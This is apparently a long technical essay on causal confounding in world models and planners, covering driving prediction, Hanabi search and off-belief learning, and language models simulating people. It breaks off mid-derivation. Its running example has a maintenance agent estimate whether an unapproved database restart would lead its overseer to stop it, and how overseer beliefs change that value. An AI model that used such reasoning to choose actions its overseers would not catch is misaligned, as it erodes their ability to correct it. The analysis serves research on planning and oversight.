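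A partial model predicts the reward from the two actions alone, without the type of bear as an input. Suppose its training data come from an agent that hugs teddies and runs from grizzlies. Every hug in those data earned 1, so the model predicts 1 for a visit followed by a hug.

| Plan | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| Visit and hug, according to the partial model | 1 |
| Visit and hug whichever bear appears | 0.25 |
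| Visit, hug a teddy but run from a grizzly | 0.5 |
| Stay at home | 0.6 |

The planner compares 1 with 0.6 and sets off for the forest, where even the best behaviour earns only 0.5 on average. The model has learned the first of these two quantities, and the planner needs the second:

- P(reward | visit, hug) = Σ P(bear | visit, hug) × P(reward | bear, hug)
- P(reward | do(visit), do(hug)) = Σ P(bear | visit) × P(reward | bear, hug)

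Both sums run over the two bears. The old policy affects the first sum through P(bear | visit, hug), which is 1 for the teddy if the agent hugs only teddies.

This is the same self-delusion as in the game with the prize and the frog, except that here the model learns from its own agent, which has more information at the second step than the model does.

The model also becomes less accurate as the agent improves. Rezende and colleagues generated 500 random policies for a version of the forest problem without the option of staying at home, and calculated what a perfectly trained partial model of each would predict. The predicted rewards were unrealistically high for models of good policies and too low for models of bad ones, which made it hard to use the latter to find a better policy.

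### Recording what the agent meant to do

Intervening on both actions removes the bias, but the planner then values a visit at 0.25 at most, because it fixes the second action before the agent has seen the bear. The planner needs a way to evaluate a policy that can respond to the bear without modeling everything the agent sees.

Rezende and colleagues give the model an extra variable, z, chosen so that the agent's observations can influence its action only through z. Given z, the action carries no further information about the bear, and back-door adjustment gives the right answer. Designers can always find such a variable in an agent they built. A simple choice is the agent's intended action, before random exploration sometimes replaces it. The model trains on both the intended and the executed action. During planning, the model predicts an intended action, the planner picks an action that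 may differ from it, and the model predicts the result.

In one test, the training data came from an agent that visited the forest half the time and made the right choice there with probability 0.9. If its mistakes count as intended, an intended hug means a teddy nine times in ten, and the corrected model contains these values:

| Intended action | How often | Value of a hug | Value of running |
|---|---|---|---|
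| Hug | ½ | 0.85 | 0 |
| Run | ½ | −0.35 | 0 |

The best plan in the forest is to follow the intention, which is worth ½ × 0.85 = 0.425, so the planner stays at home. Without z, the model's estimate for the hug would be about 0.85, and the planner would go to the forest. As expected, a policy trained inside the ordinary partial model in the test was predicted to earn more than 0.6 but earned less. A policy trained inside the corrected model earned the best possible reward, and its predicted reward was accurate.

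The same difference appeared in a T-shaped 3D maze with food placed at random on the left or right. A well-trained agent walks to the food, so in its records the chosen side is the one with the food. The ordinary model's simulated walks ended at food too often, while the corrected model's ended there about half the time, which is the correct rate.

The intended action plays the same role as the random half of the node in Richardson and Robins's split graph. For the maintenance agent, a log with both columns would show the reward for a restart when the agent had meant to file a report, which is the −2.10 calculated earlier. The log can show this only if exploration sometimes replaced an intended report with a restart. But if overseers knew that the agent frequently restarted at random, they would find restarts less suspicious, so the data would describe overseers who react differently from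 the ones the planner will face.

MuZero's own search did better on the forest problem than the theory might suggest. The model's estimate of what follows the first action alone is unbiased, because the model starts with everything the agent knew when it chose that action, but bias enters with the second action. An exhaustive search went wrong once it looked three or more steps ahead, while a shallow search relied more on the unbiased estimate. Looking further ahead can therefore make a planner's decision worse if its model is confounded.

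### When the action input is safe, and when the data come from others

Feeding an action into a world model gives the same predictions as intervening to set that action if the model's input includes everything the policy used to choose its actions, if the policy chose them at random, or if what happens between one action and the next is deterministic. It also works if the planner simulates only the policy that produced the data, but then the planner can't evaluate unusual actions.

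A model that predicts every observation in full meets the first condition for data from its own agent. Such models are slow when the observations are images, and use much of their capacity on irrelevant detail. The corrected partial model is faster, but can evaluate only policies that respond to z and to the agent's earlier actions. Models that predict compressed codes fall between these two. Rezende and colleagues warn that if compression loses some of the information the policy uses, the summary may not screen that information off. The warning applies to Stochastic MuZero, whose policy acts on real observations while its planner has only the codes.

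Recordings of people or other agents are harder to use, because nobody can go back and log what they intended. A Minecraft player who digs in an unremarkable spot may have seen ore there ten minutes earlier. A model whose memory doesn't reach back that far could learn that digging in unremarkable spots produces ore. Rezende and colleagues note that, in a medical setting, a model could learn that leaving hospital makes people healthier.

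More recordings or a larger network won't remove this kind of error. As with the records of undiagnosed maintenance agents, somebody has to record the hidden cause, run experiments or add assumptions. In the maintenance example, the hidden cause distorts only what the planner concludes about itself, because the overseer can't see it either. In driving, the hidden cause also distorts the model's predictions of other people.

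### Predicting other drivers from the car's whole future path

If a self-driving car predicts what everyone else will do and then plans around those predictions, it ignores how other drivers react to it. This makes the planner too cautious, because a car that predicts nobody will make room for it may never merge into dense traffic. *Interactive Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles in Dense Traffic* (2019) tried to include reactions by predicting how a driver would behave if the car weren't there and attributing any change from that behavior to the car.

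Tolstaya, Mahjourian and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction*, trained a network to answer the planner's "what if I did B" question directly. The network takes one vehicle's complete future path as part of its input and outputs a distribution over the other vehicles' paths for the next 15 seconds. During training, the researchers gave it the path the vehicle had actually taken, using recordings equivalent to 18 years of continuous driving. Including one vehicle's future path in the input reduced the average prediction error for the others by 10%.

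That gain has two sources. Other drivers reacted to the vehicle, which is what the planner wants to know. But the vehicle had also reacted to them, so its later moves reveal what they did earlier. Suppose a car is waiting to pull out, and in 30% of such encounters the approaching driver begins to slow down. Recorded cars pull out in 90% of the cases where the driver slowed and in 5% of the others. Then

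P(driver slowed | car pulls out) = (0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.05) = 0.27 / 0.305 ≈ 0.89

A planner that enters "pull out" as part of its path predicts that the driver will probably have slowed by then. But the driver decides first, and the car's plan can't influence that decision. If the car is going to pull out regardless, the probability that the driver slows is still 0.3.

Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka (2022), in *Interventional Behavior Prediction*, describe the conditional answer as the behaviour of a human who knows the car's plan in advance. They simulated two cars 15 metres from the point where their paths cross. The human was driving at 8 metres per second and the robot at 5, so the human would arrive first and had priority, but the robot accelerated hard. Under the conditional distribution, the human always gives way and the cars never collide. When they ran the robot's manoeuvre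 10,000 times, the human sometimes didn't give way, and braked much later when they did. The cars sometimes collided. A robot following the normal rules would seldom accelerate like that unless the human was already yielding, so conditioning on the manoeuvre makes it evidence that the human is yielding.

This resembles the case where the model treats the overseer as having been told that an outsider set the action. Here, the simulated human instead behaves as if informed of moves that the car hasn't made yet. Conditioning didn't cause this problem in the maintenance example because the overseer acted last. Drivers act before and after each of the car's moves, so conditioning on the car's whole path also changes the simulated drivers' earlier behaviour. The maintenance agent would have the same problem if it planned to ask permission and then restart. If past agents usually went ahead only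 when the overseer agreed, a model conditioned on both asking and restarting would predict that the overseer agrees.

Tang and colleagues looked for the leak in Trajectron++, a leading model at the time, using the nuScenes recordings of road traffic. They split the car's path over the next six seconds into three equal segments and measured how much each segment improved predictions of other road users' first two seconds. They used Shapley values, which divide an improvement among the inputs responsible for it. The second and third segments come too late to affect anyone's first two seconds, so under an intervention they should contribute nothing. They supplied about two-fifths of the improvement in average position error. Their share fell to almost nothing when the researchers blocked the channel through which the network read the whole path at once.

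The experiment showed that the network used the future to predict the past, though how much it did so varied greatly between scenes. It didn't measure how often this would cause a crash, which would have required letting the model drive a car.

### Letting drivers react one step at a time

The leak disappears if the model generates the future in time order. *MotionLM* (Seff, Cera and colleagues, 2023) treats traffic somewhat as a language model treats text. It divides each road user's path into half-second movements and predicts everyone's next movement from everyone's earlier ones. To test a plan, the planner fixes its own car's movements and the model generates everyone else's. The simulated drivers then respond to what the car has done so far, without access to what it will do next.

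Seff and colleagues also built a version that reveals the car's whole path to the other road users at the start. The table shows the two studies side by side, although they use different measures. Lower is better in the middle column and higher is better in the last.

| What the model sees of the car's future path | Tang and colleagues: prediction loss | Seff and colleagues: precision score |
|---|---|---|
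| Nothing | 1.86 | 0.395 |
| Only the steps already taken | 1.77 | 0.410 |
| The whole path from the start | 1.61 | 0.427 |

The version with the leak scores best in both studies because the test data come from cars that reacted to other people, so knowing a car's later moves helps predict what the others did. A developer who picks the model with the smallest error on recorded traffic will therefore tend to pick the one that misleads a planner. To prevent this, Tang and colleagues propose that a benchmark should first reject any model that uses later moves to predict earlier ones, then compare the accuracy of the rest.

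Seff and colleagues illustrate the danger with a self-driving car that has stopped behind another car and considers driving forward into the space that car occupies. In recorded traffic, the car behind moves forward because the one in front has gone. A model given the whole plan therefore predicts that the car in front will leave, which makes the plan look safe, but the self-driving car would actually hit the car in front.

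Predictions also get worse when the simulated road users can't respond to one another. A version of *MotionLM* trained with this restriction predicted overlapping paths 38% more often, for instance when a turning car didn't allow for a pedestrian.

Time order doesn't remove every false inference. Seff and colleagues say that their rollouts only approximate an intervention, because something missing from the model's inputs may influence several drivers. Suppose drivers brake for an ambulance that the sensors have missed. The model learns that when one car brakes, others soon do too. Part of that pattern is a true reaction, since a driver who sees the car ahead brake may suspect a hazard and slow down, and the simulated driver should do the same. The rest is a response to the siren and wouldn't occur if a car braked with no ambulance nearby. Tolstaya and colleagues found a similar case in which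 two cars slowed side by side for a traffic light, and their model couldn't distinguish this from one car reacting to the other.

Simulated drivers need to drive competently as well as react in the right order. Konstantinidis, Sackmann and colleagues (2025), in *Conditional Prediction by Simulation for Automated Driving*, simulate traffic in steps of 0.2 seconds, with a learned driver model controlling each vehicle based on what lies within 30 metres of it. When they trained this model only to copy recorded actions, 10.6% of vehicles had collided after ten seconds, because small errors had led to situations that the recordings didn't cover. When they instead trained it in simulation, rewarding it for driving that a second network couldn't distinguish from the recordings, collisions fell to 0.65%. The typical position error fell only from 14.4 to 13.6 metres, so most of the improvement would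 have been missed if they had measured only that.

Distelzweig, Look and colleagues (2026), in *INTERACT*, use step-by-step prediction inside a planner:

1. The planner draws up a small set of paths from the map, combining the present lane and its neighbours with five speeds. Each path stands for an intention, such as an early, fast merge.
2. For each path, a traffic model predicts everyone's next movement. The program overwrites the car's predicted movement with the planned one and continues to the next step.
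3. The planner adjusts each path to make it safer, faster or more comfortable, holding the predicted reactions fixed.
4. It carries out the adjusted path with the best score.

The second step overwrites the car's movement with the given path, which discards the probability that the car would have taken that path. Conditioning would keep this probability, so although the paper calls the step exact conditioning on the path, it is surgery. The method therefore computes an intervention within the traffic model, as a planner should.

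In the third step, the simulated drivers do not react to the adjustments. Distelzweig and colleagues justify this by arguing that people respond mainly to what a car is evidently trying to do, not to its exact path. The planner is also penalized for straying from the original path. The assumption is reasonable where reactions change gradually, but weaker near a threshold, where cutting in slightly closer might make another driver refuse to yield, just as a small change in the restart rate can make an overseer stop the agent. *INTERACT* set new records on the nuPlan and interPlan planning benchmarks, with the largest gains in scenes that required interaction. Both benchmarks run in simulation, so these gains depend on how the simulated traffic behaves.

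### Asking about a dangerous manoeuvre

A planner also needs to predict what would happen if the car swerved, ran off the road or forced its way into a gap, if only to rule those plans out. Recorded driving contains few such moves, and drivers choose when to make the risky ones. A careful driver enters a tight gap only after seeing that the other car will make room. A model that misses the signs the driver saw may wrongly learn that entering a gap causes the other car to make room.

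*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) tested two video-generating world models, Vista and GEM, on dashcam footage from the last two seconds before real crashes. The models often generated a future without a collision. The paper's new model, trained on 6,194 clips of crashes along with ordinary driving, predicted collisions more reliably and rarely generated them in routine traffic.

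Crash videos add their own selection bias, because people collect them for their bad outcomes. The researchers therefore also tested the model on 50 collision-free clips from the same accident collection. This test shows whether the look of the footage alone makes the model predict a crash, but not whether the model has learned the right crash rate for a particular manoeuvre.

*ReSim* (Yang, Chitta and colleagues, 2025) combined real driving with 88,000 clips from CARLA, a driving simulator. In some of those clips, a program chose the steering and speed at random. Random choices can't reflect anything the driver has noticed, so in these clips an action input is as good as an intervention. When told to steer off the road, Vista didn't follow the command, while *ReSim* showed the car leaving the road.

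The simulator data helped in real scenes too. Yang and colleagues took 300 difficult scenes in which one of two driving policies succeeded and the other failed, and used each world model to choose between the policies. Either policy alone scored about 47 out of 100. Choosing with Vista raised the score to 59.2, choosing with a version of *ReSim* trained only on real driving raised it to 69.7, and choosing with the full *ReSim* raised it to 74.1. Always choosing the better policy would have scored 94.2.

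These results don't show that *ReSim*'s simulated drivers react as people would. Its tests measured whether the video followed the requested path and looked realistic. The scenes for choosing a policy came from NAVSIM, a benchmark in which other traffic doesn't react to the car. Software drives the other cars in CARLA, so the random manoeuvres there can teach a model what a collision looks like but not how a person responds when someone cuts in. The crash study's road test used a pedestrian dummy on a cart, which also couldn't respond to the approaching van.

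*BirdDreams* (late 2026) addresses reactions directly. It reports that in an earlier model, OmniDreams, surrounding cars repeated their recorded movements whatever the planner's car did, which is the error of treating people as blind. *BirdDreams* instead generates new movements for these cars, and it can produce several futures from one manoeuvre, some with a collision and some without. A planner that considers only the most typical reaction may miss the one driver in ten who won't yield.

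*ReactDrive* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) first predicts where the surrounding vehicles will go and then generates a video to match. On recorded traffic, its position error for other vehicles was 9.6% lower than that of Cosmos3, the best competing model, on one dataset and 25.5% lower on another. In 623 comparisons with videos from five competitors, people preferred the reactions in *ReactDrive*'s videos 96.0% of the time.

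Both results are compatible with the leak that Tang and colleagues found. *ReactDrive* computes each vehicle's response from the car's entire planned path at once, and its description includes nothing to prevent a later move from influencing an earlier reaction. The leak would also lower the error on recorded traffic, so a lower error doesn't rule it out. Viewers may not notice the leak either, because a driver who makes room a second too early just looks polite. *ReactDrive* also predicts only one set of movements for each plan, so it can't represent a driver who might or might not yield.

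A better test would compare the model's answer with what happens when the car carries out the manoeuvre. *BranchDrive* (2026) does this in the CARLA simulator by running alternative actions and storing the results as reference futures. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, made a similar comparison for questions about recorded episodes. They kept the episodes so short that the car's action couldn't affect anyone else, and two world models still failed to match the true alternatives. Simulators make such comparisons possible, but simulated drivers react only as they were programmed to. Trying dangerous manoeuvres around real drivers would show how people react, but the risk is unacceptable.

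Until such evidence exists, a planner can at least check whether the model can predict the response to a given plan. Tolstaya and colleagues suggest calculating how likely the planned path is in ordinary driving before trusting the predicted response, and Tang and colleagues suggest a separate detector for plans unlike those in the training data. Such a check would probably flag the maintenance agent's restart, since restarts make up only about 2% of the actions in its records. The planner would then have reason to distrust its forecast of the overseer, and would need to consult the overseer or fall back on the report.

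## Planning with partners who draw conclusions from each move

Researchers can test any move in a card game as often as they like, which they can't do with dangerous manoeuvres around real drivers. The rules also determine exactly what each player has seen. When some cards are hidden, players draw conclusions from every move, and a planner loses points if it misjudges what its partner will conclude.

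The standard test is Hanabi, a cooperative game for two to five players. Its 50 cards come in five colours and are numbered 1 to 5. Players see everyone's cards except their own. Together they build one pile per colour, in order from 1 to 5, for a perfect score of 25. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or uses one of eight shared tokens to give a hint, which points out every card of one colour or number in a partner's hand. Discarding a card returns a token. If someone plays a card that doesn't fit, the team loses one of its three lives, and it scores zero if it loses them all.

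Hints are scarce in Hanabi, so players give them extra meaning. If two partners name a colour only when the card is playable, "green" also means "play this". *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019), which proposed Hanabi as a benchmark, points out that the game has no separate channel for messages. As with the restart, each move both changes the state of play and gives an onlooker information.

### Random exploration and the Simplified Action Decoder

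A learning agent has to try random moves to discover what works, and this makes its moves less informative. Hu and Foerster (2019), in *Simplified Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, work out by how much. Suppose a player makes the move it considers best with probability 1 − ε, and otherwise picks one of n moves at random. A partner who sees move u should then update as follows:

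P(situation | u) ∝ [(1 − ε) × (1 if u is best in that situation, otherwise 0) + ε/n] × P(situation)

The first term alone would rule out every situation in which the player would have preferred another move, but the second keeps them all possible. With 20 moves and ε = 0.1, a signal that fits only one situation, whose prior probability is 0.01, raises the partner's belief in that situation to about 0.65. Without exploration, the belief would rise to 1.

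Exploration would mislead the maintenance agent's overseer too. If all agents chose at random between the report and the restart 10% of the time, a restart would raise the overseer's belief in a malfunction to only 0.147, and the overseer would not stop the agent. An agent trained with such an overseer would learn that restarts are safe, then get stopped for restarting once exploration ended and the overseer knew it had ended.

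In the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), each player produces two moves per turn during training: the move it would make without exploring and the move it executes, which is sometimes random. Only the executed move affects the game, but the partners see both. They interpret the first, so the exploration rate ε drops out of their update. After training, exploration stops and the two moves coincide, so the players need no extra channel to share the first. Like the split node, SAD separates the natural action from the imposed one, but in SAD the partner actually sees both.

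Hu and Foerster first tried this on a game in which two players each hold one of two cards and the second player sees the first player's move. Players can always get 8 points without communicating, and 10 if the first move signals the card. Ordinary learning averaged about 9.5 points, and adding the unexecuted move raised the average to 9.97.

In Hanabi, they compared SAD with an otherwise identical agent, using 13 training runs of each.

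| Players | Score without SAD | Score with SAD | Perfect games without | Perfect games with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23.83 | 23.87 | 45.0% | 47.9% |
| 3 | 23.71 | 23.69 | 41.2% | 41.1% |
| 4 | 23.03 | 23.27 | 23.6% | 29.4% |
| 5 | 21.18 | 22.06 | 2.3% | 7.2% |

The gain is clear with five players and absent with three.

SAD tells the partner about every deviation from the agreed policy, but only during training. Afterwards, the partner treats every move as deliberate. If the agreed policy never makes a certain move, the partner has seen that move only when it was labelled an accident, so its response to the same move made on purpose is a guess. A planner considering an unusual action needs to predict that response.

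### SPARTA: one player deviates from an agreed policy

Lerer, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Policies via Search in Cooperative Partially Observable Games*, do make that prediction. Their method, SPARTA, starts from a policy that all the players know, called the blueprint. One player searches for improvements while the others keep to the blueprint. On each turn, the searching player:

1. works out which hands it might hold, given that its partners' past moves came from the blueprint;
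2. simulates many games for each legal move, with everyone following the blueprint after that move;
3. makes the move with the highest average score, provided it beats the blueprint's move by more than 0.05 points.

The simulated partner interprets the new move as an ordinary blueprint move and may draw a false conclusion from it. The real partner will do the same, so the search correctly includes the loss from being misread. SPARTA thus treats the deviation as a post-policy intervention that the partner doesn't take into account. For the maintenance agent, SPARTA would simulate an overseer who interprets the restart by the usual rates, and would compute the correct value of −2.2.

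The method is sound because the partner actually follows the blueprint, so the searcher's beliefs are accurate. The blueprint's own move is also always among the options, so picking the best option can lower the expected score only through sampling error. Lerer and colleagues prove that this loss is at most 2TΔ|A|/√N, where T is the maximum length of the game, Δ the range of possible scores, |A| the number of moves and N the number of simulated games per decision. This bound is very loose. For a Hanabi game of 60 turns with 20 moves each, guaranteeing a loss of at most one point would take 3.6 billion simulated games per decision, while one player's search used about 150,000 in a whole game. The measured scores are much better evidence that the method works.

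The argument fails if two players search independently. The second would interpret the first one's moves using a blueprint the first had abandoned, and form false beliefs about its own hand. Lerer and colleagues therefore have the players also agree on the search procedure, including the random seed. Each player then reruns the other's search for everything the other might have seen. The player who is moving must also search all these cases, even though it knows what it has seen, because its partner's later reasoning depends on what it would have done in the others.

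Two-player Hanabi can have nearly 10 million such cases. The players agree on a limit, and when a position has more cases than that, they can keep to the blueprint or postpone the calculation. Postponing can help because a later hint might cut 10 million cases to 100,000, which makes it easier to work out what an earlier move meant. With a limit of 10,000, the players could search on 86% of turns instead of 50%, but this took about 1,200 times as many simulated games.

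The table shows average scores for two players, with the share of perfect games in brackets. The joint searches shown used a limit of 2,000.

| Blueprint | No search | One player searches | Both search |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmartBot, a hand-written program | 22.99 (29.6%) | 24.21 (59.1%) | 24.46 (64.8%) |
| SAD | 24.08 (56.1%) | 24.53 (71.1%) | 24.61 (75.5%) |

Most of the gain came from search by a single player, whose partner did not account for it. Joint search added less and required the partner to know exactly how the searcher chooses its moves. It also becomes impractical at greater depth. *Scalable Online Planning via Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (2021) estimates that looking one move ahead for each player would require comparing about 20²⁰ joint policies, and instead briefly retrains the policy during play.

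SPARTA assumes that the searcher has an exact model of its partner's policy, which is unrealistic for a human partner. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) uses a policy trained to imitate people as the blueprint and penalises the search for deviating from it. The resulting policy predicted human moves at least as well as the imitation policy did, and scored much better when playing with itself.

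### Deviations that the partner is meant to notice

Some unusual moves work only if the partner recognises them as unusual. *Self-Explaining Deviations for Coordination* (Hu, Sokota and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which Alice wants to get down from a balcony. Bob stands below beside a lever that will release either a trampoline or a tiger. Alice can see which, but Bob sees only whether she jumps. Under their agreed policy, she stays put and he leaves the lever alone.

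If Alice searches as in SPARTA, she never jumps, because the simulated Bob follows the agreed policy and lets her fall. But a thoughtful Bob would realise that Alice would jump only if there were a trampoline, so he would pull the lever. The paper's algorithm, IMPROVISED, finds such plans by having both players independently work out the best pairing of a move that the agreed policy never makes with a response to it. Alice makes her move only if it is the better choice given what she sees. Bob has to recognise the deviation, reach the same pair and trust that she hasn't made a mistake.

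The maintenance agent can't count on that trust. If sound agents normally never restarted a database, a restart might signal an emergency, but it might equally come from a malfunction. Bob can infer that there is a trampoline because he doesn't doubt Alice's competence, whereas the overseer is unsure whether the agent is sound.

### Opponents and public belief states

An opponent will exploit any information a move reveals. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a win counts double if either player chose scissors. In equilibrium, each player chooses rock 40% of the time, paper 40% and scissors 20%, and every move then has an expected value of 0.

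A chess-style planner that looked one move ahead would calculate a value of zero for each of the three moves and have no reason to choose that mixture. If it chose rock every time, an opponent who knew this would play paper, and rock would be worth −1. The value of rock therefore depends on how often the player chooses it. Similarly, the restart's value jumps from −2.2 to 9.8 once overseers expect sound agents to restart databases more than about 4% of the time.

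The solution is to plan with whole policies. Brown and colleagues describe a game in which each player receives one of 52 cards and can fold, call or raise. In a second version, the players can't see their own cards. On each turn, the player announces the probability of each action for each possible card, 156 numbers in all. A referee who can see the card picks an action using the probabilities for that card, and everyone updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule.

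The two versions are strategically identical if all policies are common knowledge, but the second contains no private information. Its positions, called public belief states, consist of what everybody has observed and the probabilities that everybody assigns to each player's cards. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, each of these states has a single value, so a planner can look ahead much as it would in chess. *Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a forerunner of SAD, had already used public beliefs for cooperation in Hanabi.

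Brown and colleagues' program, ReBeL, looks a few moves ahead from the current public belief state and repeatedly adjusts both players' policies towards an equilibrium. Each adjustment changes what the moves reveal, so ReBeL has to recalculate the beliefs and values at the end of its lookahead. A neural network trained on games ReBeL plays against itself supplies those values. In two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, ReBeL beat Dong Kim, a top professional, by 0.165 big blinds a hand over 7,500 hands, with a standard deviation of 0.069.

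During this planning, the opponent knows the whole policy, including any change to it, so every change is a pre-policy intervention. The method would therefore give the maintenance agent's restart its announced value of 9.8, and it cannot represent an overseer who didn't hear the announcement.

A human opponent doesn't announce a policy either, so ReBeL has no access to the true public belief state. Using its own estimate would be risky. Suppose the second player in the modified rock-paper-scissors calculates that the first plays rock 40.01% of the time, paper 39.99% and scissors 20%. Always playing paper is a best response to that estimate, but an opponent who foresaw it would choose scissors and win 2 points every time. ReBeL avoids this by stopping at a randomly chosen round of adjustment and assuming that everyone plays that round's policies. One round's policies may be lopsided, but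 the average across rounds is close to an equilibrium.

This protects ReBeL from an opponent who knows its method, but it also keeps ReBeL from taking full advantage of one who doesn't. The network's input also grows with the number of private situations each player could be in, which rules out games with little common knowledge, such as Recon Chess, where players mostly can't see each other's pieces. The guarantees don't cover the maintenance example, because the agent and overseer aren't strict opponents. In such cases, the same beliefs can correspond to different values, as the two equilibria for restarts showed.

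### Off-belief learning and play with strangers

Strangers have no agreed policy for interpreting each other's moves. When researchers paired SAD agents from separate training runs, the average Hanabi score dropped from 23.97 to 2.52 because each run had produced different conventions.

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, prevent this by fixing how players interpret the past. Their agent learns a policy π₁ on the assumption that a given base policy π₀ produced all past moves and that everyone will follow π₁ from now on. The value it assigns to what it has seen is

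V(what I have seen) = Σ P(situation | what I have seen, past moves from π₀) × (value of playing π₁ from that situation)

If π₀ picks moves at random, a hint that a card is green conveys only that the card is green. The agent still gives useful hints because it expects its partner to play sensibly later. It also expects the partner to interpret those hints as if π₀ had produced them.

At each turn during training, the program draws new hidden cards from a model of what π₀'s moves would imply. It tries the agent's move with those cards, has the partner respond according to π₁, and trains the agent on the result.

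Hu and colleagues show the effect in a game where Alice sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog. She can switch on a light, give up 5 points to let Bob see the pet, or quit for 1 point. Bob then either guesses, gaining 10 points if he is right and losing 10 if he is wrong, or quits for 0.5. Agents trained by playing with themselves used the light to signal which pet it was, but separate training runs chose opposite codes, so pairs from different runs won or lost 10 points about equally often. Off-belief agents gave up the 5 points to show the pet and finished with 5 when paired with any partner trained the same way. An agent trained to expect random play in the future as well as in the past chose to quit, because a random Bob would waste the information.

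The method has exactly one solution for a given π₀ and a fixed amount of randomness in the agent's choices, so two teams that have never met should arrive at the same policy. Designers can also repeat the method, using each level's policy as the base for the next, and each level adds one step of inference. The next table compares its two-player Hanabi scores with those of Other-Play, a method that discourages conventions based on arbitrary labels, such as card colours.

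| Method | With itself | With a separately trained copy | With a bot imitating people |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

The first level scores almost 21 without any conventions, and it gets on better with the human-like bot than Other-Play does.

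This approach suits the maintenance agent only with the right base policy. If the base policy is random, the simulated overseer learns nothing about the agent's condition from a restart, so the restart scores 9.8, the same as when the planner assumes the overseer has been told about the new policy. This is harmless when both players reason that way, but a real overseer doesn't. If the designer sets the base policy to the restart rates the overseer expects, 1% and 50%, the simulated overseer reaches 0.505 and the restart scores −2.2. The method then correctly assumes that the overseer knows the old policy and hasn't heard about the new one.

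### Human conventions and language-model agents

Agents trained with off-belief learning still miss some of what people infer from moves. Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI*, calculate how often each played card should fail, given only the literal content of the hints and the cards in view, and subtract the actual failure rate. A large difference suggests that the players were relying on conventions. The difference was 1.6 percentage points for level 1 agents, 21.7 for level 5 agents and 26.2 for people.

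On the conventions that both groups used, people were no closer to level 5 than to level 2. The main difference was in hints about one card that are meant to get the partner to play another. In 193 cases, people played a card that no hint had touched, right after a colour hint about a different card. If those hints had carried only their literal meaning, 69.6% of the plays should have failed, but only 5.7% did. The pattern matches the finesse, a technique that experienced players teach one another and that Hu, Sokota and colleagues had built IMPROVISED to find. Level 5 almost never made such plays. Fukushima and Puphal suggest that an agent can't express such a hint if it interprets every move through a fixed base policy.

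*Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) also argues that suppressing arbitrary conventions isn't enough, and gives agents shared attention as another signal to coordinate on.

Language models start with some knowledge of human conventions. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) tested 17 models on the card game Hanabi. The best of them, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, couldn't consistently infer their teammates' intentions and scored below specialised agents and strong human players. Newer models do much better when they write a program to play the game. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) gave models two hours to write such a program and improve it through self-play. Some models also received a written guide to human players' conventions. The finished programs played without further help from the model.

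| Two-player Hanabi policy | With a separate run of the same method | With bots trained on human games | With a bot that follows the guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, no guide | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, with guide | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| Neural network guided by GPT-6 Astra's program | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

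The off-belief agent does well with bots trained on human games but very badly with one that follows explicit conventions. Claude Fable 5.1's programs do far better with that bot, even without the guide that explains in advance how it will interpret each hint. With the guide, their score rises from 14.87 to 20.25, close to the 21.05 the bot gets when it plays with itself. The models probably knew some of these conventions already, because they scored between 83% and 89% when Chirra and colleagues tested their recall. The strongest policy, in the last row, learned by playing with itself while a penalty kept its moves close to those of GPT-6 Astra's program, which had used the guide.

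All the partners in this table were programs, and Chirra and colleagues warn against treating the results as evidence of safe or effective coordination with people. Fukushima and Puphal found that bots trained on human games keep the conventions that people share with off-belief agents but lose the ones that only people use. A planner could therefore score well with these bots and still misjudge how a person would interpret an unusual move.

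## Language models as simulated humans

Outside card games, a planner can use a language model to simulate the people it needs to predict. The prompt describes a person and what the agent has just done, and the model writes the person's response. *A General Highly Accurate Online Planning Method Integrating Large Language Models* (2025) plans conversations this way, simulating a patient, a language student or a seller. Its prompts leave out the planner's strategy, so the simulated user responds only to the dialogue. *LLM-Powered Virtual Population for Demand Simulation and Pricing* (Huang and Wang, 2026) uses simulated shoppers to choose prices.

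A program can start two conversations with a simulated person from the same description and change only the action, which no experiment on a real overseer can do. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (Kutzner, Kacperski and colleagues, 2026) describes this apparent advantage and adds that such comparisons need validation of their own. One reason is that the two copies of the person may turn into different people.

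### How the action changes the person

Many people fit the description "a 45-year-old engineer who oversees a maintenance agent". A language model infers everything else about the engineer from the whole text, including what the agent does later. Suppose writers tend to set unapproved restarts on neglected night shifts. A model trained on their writing will then simulate a more careless engineer when the text contains an unapproved restart, although the restart can't change what the engineer was like beforehand.

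Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, call this user drift. Let L be what the prompt specifies about the person, X the person's full set of traits, a the action and Y the response. In a randomised experiment, the mix of traits is the same whatever the action:

E[Y | do(a), L] = Σ E[Y | a, X, L] × P(X | L)

The language model reads L and a before it settles on X, so it computes something else:

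E[Y | a, L] = Σ E[Y | a, X, L] × P(X | a, L)

Both sums run over the possible traits. The planner needed P(response | do(action)) but got P(response | action). Conditioning gave the planner false beliefs about itself in the earlier case, and here it gives the planner a wrong model of its overseer.

Lin and colleagues also derive the size of the bias. Let μ(a, a′) be the average response to action a from the people the model imagines on reading action a′. A simulation compares μ(1, 1) with μ(0, 0). If both imagined groups get equal weight, then

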